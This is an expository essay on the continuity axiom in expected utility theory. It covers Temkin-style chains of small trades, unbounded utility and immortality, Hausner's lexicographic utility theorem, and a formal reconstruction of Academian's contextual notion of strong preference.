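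Suppose she would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of a stubbed toe to have green socks, the same risk of a sprained ankle to avoid a stubbed toe, the same risk of a broken leg to avoid a sprained ankle, and the same risk of death to avoid a broken leg. By independence, she can replace each injury with the risk she would take to avoid it. After four steps, she accepts a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for the socks. At the Department of Transportation's rate, that risk is worth about a thousandth of a cent.

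In 2001, the philosopher Larry Temkin developed a similar argument about a series of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls one dollar at a time to zero. It seems that a large enough chance of gaining a dollar can always make up for a risk of losing one. It also seems that, for someone who is well off, no chance of an extra dollar is worth any risk of losing everything. Temkin argued that these two judgements conflict if "at least as good as" is transitive and we can replace any prize in a lottery with an equally good one without changing the lottery's value.

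Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof was circular, because it assumed that the value of a lottery is its expected utility, and expected utility already implies continuity in every case. They supplied a proof that avoids this assumption. Take five outcomes, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e, each only slightly worse than the one before, and suppose that continuity holds for neighbours. Then there are probabilities p, p′ and p″, all strictly between 0 and 1, such that

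b ~ pa + (1−p)c,

c ~ p′b + (1−p′)d,

d ~ p″c + (1−p″)e.

Substituting the lottery in the third line for d in the second, and the result for c in the first, makes b exactly as good as a lottery that offers nothing better than a and gives e with probability (1−p)(1−p′)(1−p″), which is 1/8 if all three probabilities are 1/2. This lottery still has b and c among its prizes, but the full independence axiom lets us eliminate them. With the same probabilities, b is then exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of e. If indifference held at even odds at every step of Temkin's series, an income of $1,000,000 would be exactly as good as a gamble on $1,000,001 with a 1 in 1,000,001 risk of having no income at all.

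Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Temkin has long been suspicious of transitivity, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz regard giving it up as a desperate measure.

Substituting equally good prizes is more open to doubt, since Allais's cases count against it. Those cases have less force here because another version of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's proof replaces an outcome only with a lottery between its two neighbours, which differ little in value.

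Giving up independence altogether doesn't help much either, because Stefánsson reaches nearly the same conclusion from a different premise. If the worse outcome in a lottery between two outcomes is replaced with the one just below it, some increase in the chance of the better outcome should make up for the change. This is hard to deny for someone who wants as much lifetime income as possible, because the replacement is only a dollar worse and probabilities can change by as little as we like. By continuity for neighbours, the second-best outcome is as good as some lottery between the best and the third-best. The third-best can then be replaced with the fourth-best, and so on down to the worst, with the chance of the best outcome raised each time to compensate. If indifference is transitive, the second-best outcome is therefore as good as a gamble between the best and the worst.

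The remaining premise is that neighbouring outcomes can always be traded, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think it is the false one. Somewhere in Temkin's series, satisfactory incomes give way to unsatisfactory ones. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz don't find it irrational for someone who is sure of a satisfactory life to refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one for a small improvement, however small the risk. Suppose the line falls at $20,000. Then she would refuse any gamble between $20,001 and $19,999, whatever the odds, if she could have $20,000 for certain. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne objected that it is irrational to give a line so much importance when the outcomes on either side barely differ. In the dollar example, this objection seems right to me only if the line is arbitrary, because a dollar that decides whether someone can pay for a medicine matters more than other dollars.

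The line may also be vague. No single dollar separates satisfactory incomes from unsatisfactory ones, just as no single grain separates a heap of sand from a few scattered grains. It is then indeterminate whether continuity holds for neighbours in the doubtful region. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the premise is so tempting because none of its instances is definitely false. The same is true of the principle that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet repeated use of that principle implies that a single grain is a heap. On one standard theory of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true wherever we draw the line. Continuity fails for some pair of neighbours wherever we draw it, so it definitely fails for some pair, although there is no particular pair for which it definitely fails.

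A third possibility is that some neighbours are incomparable with the gambles around them. Then there may be no odds at which b is exactly as good as a gamble between a and c, and without such odds the proof cannot start. Derek Parfit used imprecise comparisons to block a similar chain in population ethics, one that leads from a large population with excellent lives to a vast one with lives barely worth living.

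Incomparability does not always spare the sock-chooser from having to accept a small risk of death for green socks, however. Suppose that, like the cocoa drinker, she has several utility functions and prefers one lottery to another when it has higher expected utility on all of them. If there are finitely many functions, and each ranks green socks above red and red above death, each sets a positive limit on the acceptable risk, and she must accept any risk below the lowest limit. With infinitely many functions, there may be no lowest positive limit. Let death have utility −1 on the first function, −2 on the second, −3 on the third and so on, with red socks at 0 and green at 1 on all of them. The gamble has higher expected utility than red socks on the kth function only if e is below 1/(k+1), and no positive e is below all of these limits. She therefore prefers green socks to red but never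 prefers a gamble with a risk of death to red socks for certain. When the risk is small, she doesn't prefer the certain red socks either, because the gamble has higher expected utility on the first few functions. She may decline the gamble, but she cannot hold that declining is better, and her preferences are no longer complete.

Stefánsson proposes a threshold that applies only to catastrophes. In an example with ten outcomes, the worst, O₁, is catastrophic, and the other nine satisfy continuity among themselves. A gamble that risks O₁ can be as good as a certain outcome only if its good prize ranks at least seven places above that outcome. O₃ is as good as some gamble between O₁₀ and O₁, but no gamble between O₉ and O₁ is as good as O₈. This fits the attitude of someone who would risk her life for a large improvement but not for a small one.

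A defender of the utility theorem cannot adopt this proposal, because it conflicts with independence. Suppose one option is O₈ for certain and the other is a gamble that gives O₉ with a tiny risk of O₁. We can mix both options with the same small chance of O₁₀. In the right proportion, the chances of O₁₀ and O₁ on the gamble's side are together as good as a chance of O₃, so we can replace them with it, which removes the catastrophe from the comparison. If the original risk was small enough, the advantage of O₉ over O₈ now makes the gamble's side better. By independence, the original gamble was then better than O₈ for certain.

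These replies mostly place the break between tolerable outcomes and terrible ones. In the sock example, it may be more natural to place it at the other end of the chain. Someone may prefer green socks so slightly that she would accept no added risk of a stubbed toe to get them. The chain from socks to death then breaks at the first link, and her preferences among stubbed toes, broken legs and death can all obey continuity. Unknowns could add smaller harms to the chain, such as a moment's itch, but it gives no evidence that every human preference, however slight, is worth some risk of the next harm in the series.

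### Living forever

Yudkowsky's remark may not conflict with continuity. JGWeissman, another commenter on Academian's post, pointed out that Yudkowsky treats infinity only as a limit of finite values, and rephrased the remark accordingly: for every finite N there is some finite M such that Yudkowsky prefers an 80% chance of M years, with a further 0.0001% chance of a googolplex years, to an 80.0001% chance of N years.

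A violation of continuity requires one fixed outcome that outweighs another at every probability, however small. In JGWeissman's version, M instead depends on N and on whatever probability we use in place of 0.0001%. Someone whose utility equals the number of years she lives has preferences of this kind, since an M that exceeds N by 1.25 parts in a million is always enough for her. Her preferences still satisfy continuity for all lotteries with finitely many prizes, because every lifespan has an ordinary real number as its utility.

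Her utility must be unbounded, though. If the utility of finite lives had an upper bound, then for an N whose utility is close enough to that bound, no M could improve on it enough to compensate for the 0.0001% chance that now brings only a googolplex years.

Even with living forever as an outcome, the original remark fits a real-valued utility function. For example, N years could have utility N/(N+1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and living forever could have utility 2. The option with an 80% chance of living forever then has an expected utility of at least 1.6, while an 80.0001% chance of N years has an expected utility of less than 0.800001, whatever N is. So the remark alone does not prove that Yudkowsky's utility is unbounded, although he thought it did.

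If the utility of finite lives is unbounded and living forever is better than any of them, no real number is high enough to be the utility of living forever, because some finite lifespan will exceed whatever number we choose. Any chance of living forever would then also be better than any finite life for certain. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of living forever, with immediate death otherwise, would be better than N years for certain. With the utility of immediate death set at 0, some finite lifespan has more than a million times the utility of N years, so a one-in-a-million chance of that lifespan is better than N years for certain. By independence, the same chance of living forever is better still.

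This is Pascal's wager with years in place of bliss. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories with this consequence "infinity-obsessed". They argue that the problem affects "reckless" theories in general, whether or not those theories use expected utility. Reckless theories are those on which any sure thing is worth giving up for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain.

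JGWeissman's version avoids the problem by assigning utilities only to states of a finite universe. Academian replied that one can value immortality directly, as there being no time at which one dies. JGWeissman thought this still presupposed an infinite amount of time. They disagree about what belongs in X, and the answer determines whether an agent with unbounded utility for finite lives satisfies continuity.

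Unbounded utility creates a problem even when every life is finite. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky starts with an 80% chance of living 10^(10,000,000,000) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. An agent with unbounded utility will accept a slightly lower chance of survival if the promised life is long enough, and will keep accepting such trades. *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes the result as almost certain death, with perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of an unimaginably long life. If each trade lowers the chance of survival by one part in a million, it takes about 2.3 billion trades to reach that chance.

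According to Lehmann, Aumann argued for bounded utility on similar grounds. If utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, there would be a prize so good that a gamble offering that chance of the prize, and death otherwise, would be better than the certainty of a long and happy life. Aumann found this unreasonable. Lehmann replies that the argument does not count against infinite utility. A long and happy life may be infinitely better than death on the operating table and also be the best possible outcome, so that there is no greater prize to gamble for. The surgery patient can therefore agree with Aumann and still violate continuity.

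## Ranking by several utilities in order of priority

An agent who accepts no risk of death for green socks violates continuity, but she can still satisfy the order and independence axioms. If she does, two utility functions can describe her preferences even though a single one cannot.

Let the outcomes be immortality, death, green socks, red socks and no socks. One utility function, u₁, gives immortality 1, death −1 and everything else 0. The other, u₂, gives green socks 2, red socks 1 and everything else 0. She prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected u₁, and compares expected u₂ only if the two lotteries tie on u₁. Here are four lotteries, from best to worst:

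| Lottery | Expected u₁ | Expected u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality with probability one in a million, otherwise red socks | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |
| Green socks for certain | 0 | 2 |
| Red socks for certain | 0 | 1 |
| Death with probability one in a million, otherwise green socks | −0.000001 | 1.999998 |

She strictly prefers green socks to red, but she would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the green ones. Raising u₂(green) from 2 to a billion would not change this.

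The values 1 and −1 determine how she weighs immortality against death. An even chance of immortality or death has the same expected u₁ as socks and an expected u₂ of 0, so she ranks it below red socks for certain. But a 51% chance of immortality, with death otherwise, has an expected u₁ of 0.02, so she ranks it above green socks for certain. A more cautious agent could have u₁(death) = −99, and would then want a chance of immortality above 99%.

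Decision theorists call this kind of ranking lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

### What is left without continuity

In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that every ranking of lotteries that satisfies order and independence has this form. Blume and colleagues state the result for a set of n outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy the two axioms if and only if there are utility functions u₁, …, u_K, with K no greater than n − 1, such that p ≽ q exactly when

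(EU₁(p), …, EU_K(p)) ≥_L (EU₁(q), …, EU_K(q)).

Here EUₖ(p) is the expected value of uₖ under p. The sign ≥_L means that the two lists are equal or that the left-hand list has the larger number at the first place where they differ. When K = 1, this is the ordinary utility theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already mentioned lexicographic utility in the appendix to their book.

So even without continuity, the agent still averages utilities at every level, weighting them by their probabilities. But there may then be differences between outcomes that no odds can balance against each other.

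No formula, whether an average or something more complicated, can combine u₁ and u₂ into a single score that preserves the agent's ranking. Suppose one did. For each probability t below 1, consider two lotteries that give immortality with probability t and otherwise give red socks in one lottery and green socks in the other. The agent prefers the green version, so there is a gap between its score and the lower score of the red version. Gaps for different values of t cannot overlap, because she prefers both lotteries with the higher t to both lotteries with the lower one. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as values of t. This is impossible, because the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the values of t cannot.

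### Finding the utilities one at a time

Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric proof of Hausner's theorem. It is easiest to picture with three outcomes: green socks, red socks and death. We can describe any change from one lottery to another by two numbers, the change g in the probability of green socks and the change d in the probability of death. The probability of red socks then changes by −g − d, since the three probabilities sum to 1.

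Independence implies that whether a change from one lottery to another is an improvement depends only on the change's direction, because mixing both lotteries with a third shrinks the change without altering the preference. It also implies that the sum of two improvements is an improvement. Plotted in a plane, the improvements therefore form a convex region H that widens from the origin. H does not contain the origin, because no lottery is better than itself.

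The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a straight line through the origin that has no part of H on its far side. This line defines the first utility function, which is positive for changes on the near side and zero for changes along the line. For an agent who satisfies continuity, H is everything strictly on the near side, and she is indifferent to changes along the line. For example, if she would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of death for green socks, then along the line a gain of a million units in g offsets one unit in d.

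For the sock-chooser, the line is the g-axis, where the risk of death does not change. Every change that lowers the risk is an improvement and lies on the near side. But half of the axis also belongs to H, because a higher chance of green socks at the same risk of death is an improvement. The first utility function, with −1 for death and 0 for both colours, gives these changes the value zero. We therefore apply the theorem again to the improvements on the axis. This gives a second utility function, with 1 for green socks and 0 for red, and no improvements remain at zero.

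With n outcomes, the changes fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, since the other probabilities determine the last one. Each round leaves the remaining improvements in a space with at least one fewer dimension, so there can be at most n − 1 rounds. The agent with five outcomes could have needed four levels of utility, but she needs only two.

If there are infinitely many outcomes, the list of utilities may have to be infinite, and Hausner's general method does not show how long it is. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, gives a test that refers only to preferences. Three options a ≻ b ≻ c form a jump when every mixture of a and c is better than b, however small the chance of a. Immortality, green socks and red socks are an example. Given order and independence, an agent needs at most n utilities exactly when no descending series of n + 2 options contains n jumps in a row.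 For n = 1 the test forbids jumps, which is half of the continuity axiom, and independence supplies the other half.

### How much freedom the numbers have

In Hausner's theorem, the functions u′₁, …, u′_K represent the same preferences as u₁, …, u_K if and only if, for every k,

u′_k = a_k1·u₁ + a_k2·u₂ + … + a_kk·u_k + b_k, with a_kk > 0.

For k = 1 this reduces to u′₁ = a₁₁u₁ + b₁, the same rule as for an ordinary VNM utility. The sock-chooser's first utility for green socks therefore remains exactly halfway between those for death and immortality on every permitted scale.

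For k = 2 there is an extra term, a₂₁u₁, whose coefficient can be any number, even a negative one. The agent uses u₂ only to compare lotteries that tie on u₁, so the extra term adds the same amount to both. For example, suppose we replace u₂ with u₂ − 5u₁. The values for socks stay the same, but immortality now has −5 and death has 5, more than green socks. Her ranking doesn't change, because death and green socks differ on u₁ and she therefore doesn't use the second utility to compare them.

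It therefore makes no sense to ask how much she dislikes death at the second level, though outcomes that tie on u₁ can be compared there. On every version of u₂, green socks are twice as far above no socks as red socks are. An even chance of immortality or death also ties with the sock outcomes on u₁, and every version of u₂ gives it the same value as having no socks.

The leading component of a list is the first utility function that is not constant on the set of outcomes in question. On the full set of five outcomes, it is u₁. On the three outcomes that concern socks, u₁ is always 0, so the leading component is u₂. Adding a multiple of u₁ to u₂ then adds only a constant, so on this smaller set u₂ is unique up to positive scaling and an added constant, like any VNM utility. In both cases, the leading component is by itself the VNM utility function of an agent who satisfies continuity. On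 the full set, that agent is indifferent between green and red socks, and the sock-chooser shares all her strict preferences.

### How preferences sort themselves into levels

In *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971), Peter Fishburn used preference intervals to derive the levels directly from the agent's preferences. If x ≻ y, the interval from x to y contains every lottery that is no better than x and no worse than y.

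Two intervals are finitely comparable if each takes up more than a zero share of the smallest interval that contains both. To measure these shares, we give the top of the containing interval the value 1 and the bottom the value 0, and place everything else by comparing it with mixtures of the top and bottom, as in the standard gamble. The interval from red socks to no socks takes up half of the interval from green socks to no socks, so these two are finitely comparable. The interval from immortality to green socks is not finitely comparable with the interval from green socks to red socks. On a scale from immortality to red socks, green socks have the value 0, because any chance of immortality, however small, is better than green socks.

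*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) expresses the same idea for quantities in general. Two quantities have the same order of magnitude if some finite multiple of each exceeds the other. By this standard, even a millimetre and a light year have the same order of magnitude. An infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number, does not have the same order of magnitude as either. If ε is an infinitesimal, we can write the sock-chooser's two utilities as one quantity, u₁ + εu₂, so that green socks are worth 2ε and red socks ε. This doesn't contradict the impossibility of a single real-valued score, because 2ε is not a real number.

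Order and independence make finite comparability an equivalence relation, which sorts the intervals into classes. Continuity holds exactly when there is only one class. When it fails, the levels correspond to how deeply the classes are nested, and there can be many classes at one level. For example, the interval from green to red socks is not in the same class as the interval from "half a chance of immortality, otherwise green socks" to "half a chance of immortality, otherwise red socks". Any interval that contains both also spans a 50% chance of immortality, and each has a zero share compared with that. There are two levels in this example because the classes are nested two deep. The class that contains the interval from immortality to green socks covers all the lotteries, and inside it each value of u₁ strictly between −1 and 1 has its own class for preferences about socks.

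So no theorist has to decide in advance which preferences take priority. In *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026) derive priorities in much the same way for a social planner, with numbers of people in place of probabilities. They treat two positions in society as comparable if enough people in either position would be at least as good as one person in the other, and they require continuity only among comparable positions. The planner then maximises one sum of utilities and uses the next only to break ties. The planner may lower some people's nutrition to pay for other people's medicine, but never to pay for art classes. If all positions are comparable, the planner is an ordinary utilitarian.

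If the argument from chains of small trades holds for all of a person's preferences, then all of that person's intervals belong to one class and the list has one entry. Hausner's theorem allows this but does not require it.

Priority is also different from incomparability, since the sock-chooser's preferences are complete. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) describe someone whose preferences have both features. She cares about fame, love and money, and finds fame and love infinitely more valuable than money. McCarthy and colleagues treat this as equivalent to valuing money only as a tiebreaker. She has no preference between one unit of fame and one unit of love, although she would rather have two units of either than one of the other. Extra money would decide between two lives with equal fame and love.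 But no amount of money would decide between the unit of fame and the unit of love, because they are incomparable rather than tied.

### Adding outcomes that outrank the rest

Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, builds a lexicographic utility from an ordinary one. He starts with a set of outcomes on which continuity holds, such as green, red and no socks, and adds an outcome x that is "incommensurably preferable" to them. This means that for any y and z in the original set and any positive probability q, however small,

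qx + (1−q)z ≻ y.

Herzberg proves that, given order and independence, we can keep the old utility function U and add the probability of x as a higher-priority utility. A lottery that gives x with probability p, and otherwise a lottery y over the old outcomes, gets the pair (p, (1−p)U(y)). If x is immortality, a lottery that gives a 1% chance of immortality and otherwise green socks gets (0.01, 0.99 × 2), or (0.01, 1.98), the same pair that u₁ and u₂ give.

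We can repeat the step by adding an outcome that outranks everything so far, including x. In one of Herzberg's examples, a military commander may think that nearly everything should be risked to win a war, and that all supplies should be risked to save manpower. Supplies then have an ordinary utility, saving manpower outranks any quantity of supplies, and victory outranks both. Pascal's wager takes only one step, with salvation as the added outcome.

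The construction can also add an outcome at the bottom of the ranking. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) add a catastrophe so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery, meaning one with no chance of catastrophe. If continuity holds among the safe lotteries, utility has exactly two levels. The catastrophe gets (−1, 0), and each safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. A lottery's first entry is therefore the negative of its probability of catastrophe.

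The order in which we add outcomes matters. If we added immortality to the socks and then added death as a catastrophe in this sense, there would be three levels, with death outranking immortality. The agent would then prefer red socks for certain to a 99.9999% chance of immortality with a one-in-a-million risk of death. The sock-chooser in the running example is willing to trade immortality and death against each other, so her u₁ puts both on the same level. She would take the gamble, since its expected u₁ is 0.999998.

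### Avoiding ruin and reaching a target

The economist John Chipman applied lexicographic preferences to investment. In an example from Blume and colleagues, one possible level of wealth is negative and counts as ruin, and all the others are positive. The first utility is 0 for ruin and 1 for everything else. The second is −1 for ruin and equals the investor's wealth otherwise. The investor therefore minimises the probability of ruin, and maximises expected wealth among investments with the same probability of ruin.

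Suppose the investor can have £3 million for certain, an even chance of £2 million or £6 million, or a 99.9% chance of £100 million with bankruptcy otherwise. She picks the even chance, because it carries no risk of ruin and averages £4 million, and she ranks the gamble on £100 million last. By the uniqueness clause, any other number could replace the value of −1 for ruin in the second utility without changing this ranking, because she consults that utility only when the chances of ruin are equal.

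Under a variant of the rule, a person first maximises the chance of reaching some target wealth and then uses expected utility to choose among options that tie. Chipman proposed this to explain why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which Milton Friedman and Savage had tried to explain with a single utility function. For example, someone may buy a ticket because it is her only chance of reaching the target. If insuring her house leaves that chance unchanged, she decides by expected utility, and she insures if her utility function makes her averse to risk.

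The second entry can also record a dislike of risk directly. Nakamura describes an investor who prefers the higher average return and, when averages are equal, the smaller variance. Variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return, so when averages are equal, the smaller variance goes with the smaller average squared return. The utilities x and −x², in that order, therefore represent this investor's preferences, even though variance is not an expected utility. She prefers £100 for certain to an even chance of nothing or £200, but if the prize rises to £201, she takes the gamble because its average is 50p more than the certain £100.

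### Decisions in sequence

Hausner's theorem concerns a single choice among lotteries. Shakerinava and colleagues extend it to agents who act repeatedly and care about whole sequences of events. They have in mind AI systems with a safety requirement that no other goal may outweigh. They add the axiom that putting the same event at the start of every sequence either leaves the agent's ranking of the sequences unchanged or makes her indifferent among all of them. For example, wearing green socks on Monday would not change how she ranks possible Tuesdays, but dying on Monday would make her indifferent among them.

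If e is an event and τ the sequence that follows it, the axioms imply that

u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where u and r are lists of numbers and Γ(e) is a matrix. This comes from the uniqueness clause. If putting e first leaves the ranking unchanged, the utilities before and after the change must be related in one of the permitted ways. Each entry of the new list can therefore include multiples of the earlier entries in the old list, but not of the later ones. When e makes everything after it irrelevant, Γ(e) is zero.

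With one catastrophe and two levels, the first entry carries forward the probability of catastrophe. The second entry weights the reward for e by the probability that the catastrophe never happens afterwards.

For ordinary utilities, there is always a fixed rule that is best from every starting point and involves no random choice, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and future rewards count for less than present ones. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same is true of lexicographic utilities. It is not true in general for an agent who maximises one utility subject to a limit on another. Suppose she may run at most a 1% risk. A safe route has a reward of 1, and a route with a 2% risk has a reward of 3. The dangerous route breaks the limit, but tossing a fair coin to choose between the two gives a 1% risk and an average reward of 2, which is the best she can do.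 This violates independence, because she ranks the safe route above the dangerous one but ranks an even mixture of the two above the safe route. A lexicographic agent who puts safety first takes the safe route.

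## Strong preference relative to a set of outcomes

The sock-chooser prefers green socks to red, but her first utility, u₁, assigns them the same value. On its own, u₁ is still an ordinary VNM utility function, and whenever it gives two lotteries different values, it ranks them as she does. Academian proposes reading every VNM utility function as representing the agent's more important preferences, though it may leave out the less important ones.

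### The proposal

Academian uses "context" to mean the set of outcomes that the lotteries being compared could produce. This set usually contains more than the available options. Someone choosing socks from a drawer may have only two options, but the context also includes death if some of the lotteries she ranks carry a risk of it.

Within a context, a strong preference is one that is "comparable in some non-zero ratio to the strongest preferences in the context". Academian suggests a contextual strength interpretation, in which the VNM axioms apply only to strong preferences, called VNM-preferences. VNM-indifference is the lack of a strong preference in either direction. So if a VNM utility function gives two outcomes the same number, that means only that the agent would not sacrifice any probability of the important things in that context to get one instead of the other.

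In Academian's example, a Small context contains only socks and ice cream, and a Big context adds immortal happiness and human extinction. The agent has a separate utility function for each. Her preference for green socks over red may be strong in the Small context, because she would accept a slightly lower chance of ice cream to get the green ones, but it may not be strong in the Big context.

A context can also consist mostly of disasters. Academian compares a 90% chance of extinction by nuclear war with a 60% chance of extinction by nuclear war and a 30% chance of extinction by asteroids. Both options leave a 10% chance of no extinction. Suppose someone prefers the second option, and would still prefer it if the chance of no extinction fell to 9.9% and the chance of extinction by asteroids rose to 30.1%. Let nuclear war have utility 0 and no extinction utility 1. The first option is then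 worth 0.1 and the altered second option 0.301 × u(asteroids) + 0.099, so u(asteroids) must be above 0.001/0.301, or about 0.0033. Her preference is strong in this context because she would give up some chance of survival for a different kind of extinction. These finite utilities don't imply that she would risk extinction for socks, because socks are not in the context.

Academian accepts a commenter's point that the agent might like not knowing how the end will come. If so, her choice doesn't show which disaster she prefers, and her taste violates the independence axiom.

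### An exact definition

Academian offers a non-zero ratio as an intuitive definition and proves nothing from it. The exact version below and the results that follow from it are a reconstruction.

Let C be a finite context. The agent's underlying preference, ≻, is what she prefers all things considered, even if only to break a tie. Suppose that it satisfies order and independence for lotteries over C. Then she strongly prefers p to q in C if, for all lotteries r and s over C, there is some number e strictly between 0 and 1 such that

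(1−e)p + e·r ≻ (1−e)q + e·s.

If she strongly prefers p to q, she still prefers p mixed with a small enough share of r to q mixed with the same share of s. Here r can be as bad as the context allows, and s as good.

Strong preference implies ordinary preference. If we choose r = p and s = q, the two mixtures are p and q, so p ≻ q. The sock-chooser shows that the converse is false.

We only need to check one pair, a worst outcome for r and a best outcome for s. By independence, any other choice makes p's side no worse and q's side no better. So if some e works for this pair, it works for every pair.

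Take the context of green, red and no socks, with utilities 2, 1 and 0. To check whether she strongly prefers green to red, let r be no socks and s green socks. The condition becomes

(1−e) × 2 + e × 0 > (1−e) × 1 + e × 2,

which holds whenever e is below 1/3. At e = 1/4, for example, she compares a 75% chance of green socks and a 25% chance of none with a 75% chance of red socks and a 25% chance of green. The first is worth 1.5 and the second 1.25. So her preference for green is strong in this context.

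A larger context also includes immortality and death. Let r be death and s immortality. On u₁, which takes priority, the green side is worth −e and the red side e. The red side is better for every positive e, so she does not strongly prefer green socks to red in this context. She does not strongly prefer red to green either, since she does not prefer red at all. The two are therefore VNM-indifferent, although she would choose the green pair over the red.

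McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, use a similar condition to compare two preferences with each other. Suppose x ≻ y and s ≻ t. The two preferences are comparable, or "relatively finite", if for some ε strictly between 0 and 1

(1−ε)x + ε·t ≻ (1−ε)y + ε·s and

(1−ε)s + ε·y ≻ (1−ε)t + ε·x.

Each preference can then outweigh a small enough share of the other. If the preference for x over y instead outweighs the preference for s over t no matter how small a share the first has, the second is infinitesimal relative to the first.

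Comparability sorts preferences into classes. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, for a complete preference relation that satisfies independence, these classes correspond one to one with the levels of a lexicographic utility that has no superfluous levels. Comparability does not depend on where in the ranking the two preferences lie, so preferring green socks to red socks is comparable to preferring green socks to red socks as the consolation prize in a lottery for immortality.

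We can now replace the intuitive definition. In a finite context, the strongest preference is for a best outcome over a worst one, and the strong preferences are those comparable to it. If s is the best outcome and t the worst, the first condition is the check we just made on the socks. The second holds automatically when ε is small.

### Why strong preferences satisfy continuity

By Hausner's theorem, a list of utility functions represents the agent's underlying preference over C. If every function in the list is constant on C, she is indifferent among all the lotteries and has no strong preferences. Otherwise, let v be the leading component, the first function in the list that is not constant on C. The claim is that she strongly prefers p to q exactly when p has the higher expected v.

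Let d be the expected v of p minus that of q, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values of v on C. The expected v of (1−e)p + e·r exceeds that of (1−e)q + e·s by

(1−e)d + e(EV(r) − EV(s)),

where EV(r) and EV(s) are the expected v of r and s.

Suppose first that d is positive. EV(r) − EV(s) can be no lower than −D, so the whole expression is at least (1−e)d − eD. This is positive whenever

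e < d/(d + D).

The functions before v are all constant on C, so they tie. v therefore determines her preference, and she prefers p's side. In the sock context, d = 1 and D = 2, so the limit is 1/3.

Suppose d is zero or negative. Let r be an outcome with the lowest v and s one with the highest. The expression becomes (1−e)d − eD, which is negative for every e, so she prefers q's side however small e is. Hence she does not strongly prefer p to q. This completes the proof.

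Strong preference is therefore a ranking by the expected value of a single function. Any such ranking satisfies order, independence and continuity, by the easy direction of the utility theorem. We assumed order and independence for the underlying preference, but not continuity, so an agent can violate continuity in her underlying preferences and still satisfy it in her strong ones.

The sock-chooser's underlying preferences violate continuity over green socks, red socks and death. Continuity for strong preferences does not apply to these three outcomes, because she does not strongly prefer green to red. It applies to immortality, red socks and death, and it holds for them because she strongly prefers a 51% chance of immortality and a 49% chance of death to red socks.

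Since v is unique up to its zero point and unit, an interviewer could measure it with the standard gamble. The interviewer offers the sock-chooser either socks for certain or a gamble between immortality and death. The sock-chooser switches to the gamble as soon as the chance of immortality exceeds 50%, whether the socks are green or red. The interviewer would record 0.5 for both colours and could truthfully report that green and red socks have the same VNM utility in this context.

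### Adding outcomes to a context

Suppose we enlarge a finite context C to a finite context C′, and the agent's underlying preference satisfies order and independence on C′ as well. Then the strong preferences among lotteries over C either all stay the same or all disappear.

To see why, let v′ be the leading component on C′ of a list of utility functions for C′. The functions before v′ are constant on C′, and therefore on C. If v′ varies on C, it is the leading component there too, and every strong preference among lotteries over C remains. If v′ is constant on C, it gives all those lotteries the same value, so no strong preference among them remains. The enlargement therefore cannot reverse a strong preference among lotteries over C or create a new one.

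For example, if we add ice cream to the sock context, with a utility of 50 on the same scale, the limit on e for green over red falls from 1/3 to 1/51, but the preference is still strong. If we then add death, which she would not risk for any of these things, she no longer strongly prefers green to red or ice cream to no socks.

Adding death cannot erase only the most trivial of the old strong preferences. Suppose that she would run some risk of death to avoid a broken leg, but none to have green socks. Then she would not risk a broken leg for green socks either. So in a context that contains both the socks and a broken leg, her preference about socks was not strong even before we added death.

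Academian writes that in bigger contexts, VNM-preference indicates stronger preferences and VNM-indifference indicates a weaker kind of indifference. This is true if "stronger" includes "equally strong", because adding outcomes doesn't always change which preferences count as strong. Adding a thousand flavours of ice cream may not change this, but adding death does. Herzberg's construction adds an outcome that outranks all the others, and the old strong preferences then always stop being strong.

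The same two cases occur when researchers convert utilities from a narrow set of outcomes to a wider one. In the seizure study by Robinson and colleagues, a day with a seizure has utility p + (1−p)H, where H is the utility of the anchor state on the scale from death to perfect health. If H is below 1, the differences between kinds of seizure remain but all shrink in the same proportion. If a respondent would accept no risk of death to avoid the anchor state, H is 1, and every kind of seizure has utility 1 whatever p is, even if the respondent much prefers one kind to another.

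### Strength is not intensity

A preference can be strong relative to a set of outcomes without feeling strong. Suppose the sock-chooser can take one of two flights that differ only in their risk of a fatal crash, which is two in a billion for one and one in a billion for the other. She may feel nothing about the difference, but she still strongly prefers the safer flight in the context with death and immortality, and would give up about a one-in-a-billion chance of immortality to take it. Her preference for green socks is not strong in that context, even though wearing them may delight her all day.

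To interpret utilities as measures of felt or judged strength, we need further conditions. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* starts from an agent's judgments about how large the differences between her preferences are. Its main condition is that if she judges the difference between acts a and b equal to the difference between acts a′ and b′ in every state of the world, she must judge the two differences equal overall. The definition of strong preference above uses only her preferences among lotteries.

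A strong preference also doesn't have to be large. In the flight example, the preference's ratio to the strongest preference is one in two billion, and any positive ratio is enough to make a preference strong. A preference that is merely too small to measure is still strong, so Academian's description of the preference for green socks as undetectable on a scale that includes immortal happiness could be misleading. She is VNM-indifferent only if she would refuse to make the sacrifice at every positive probability, however small.

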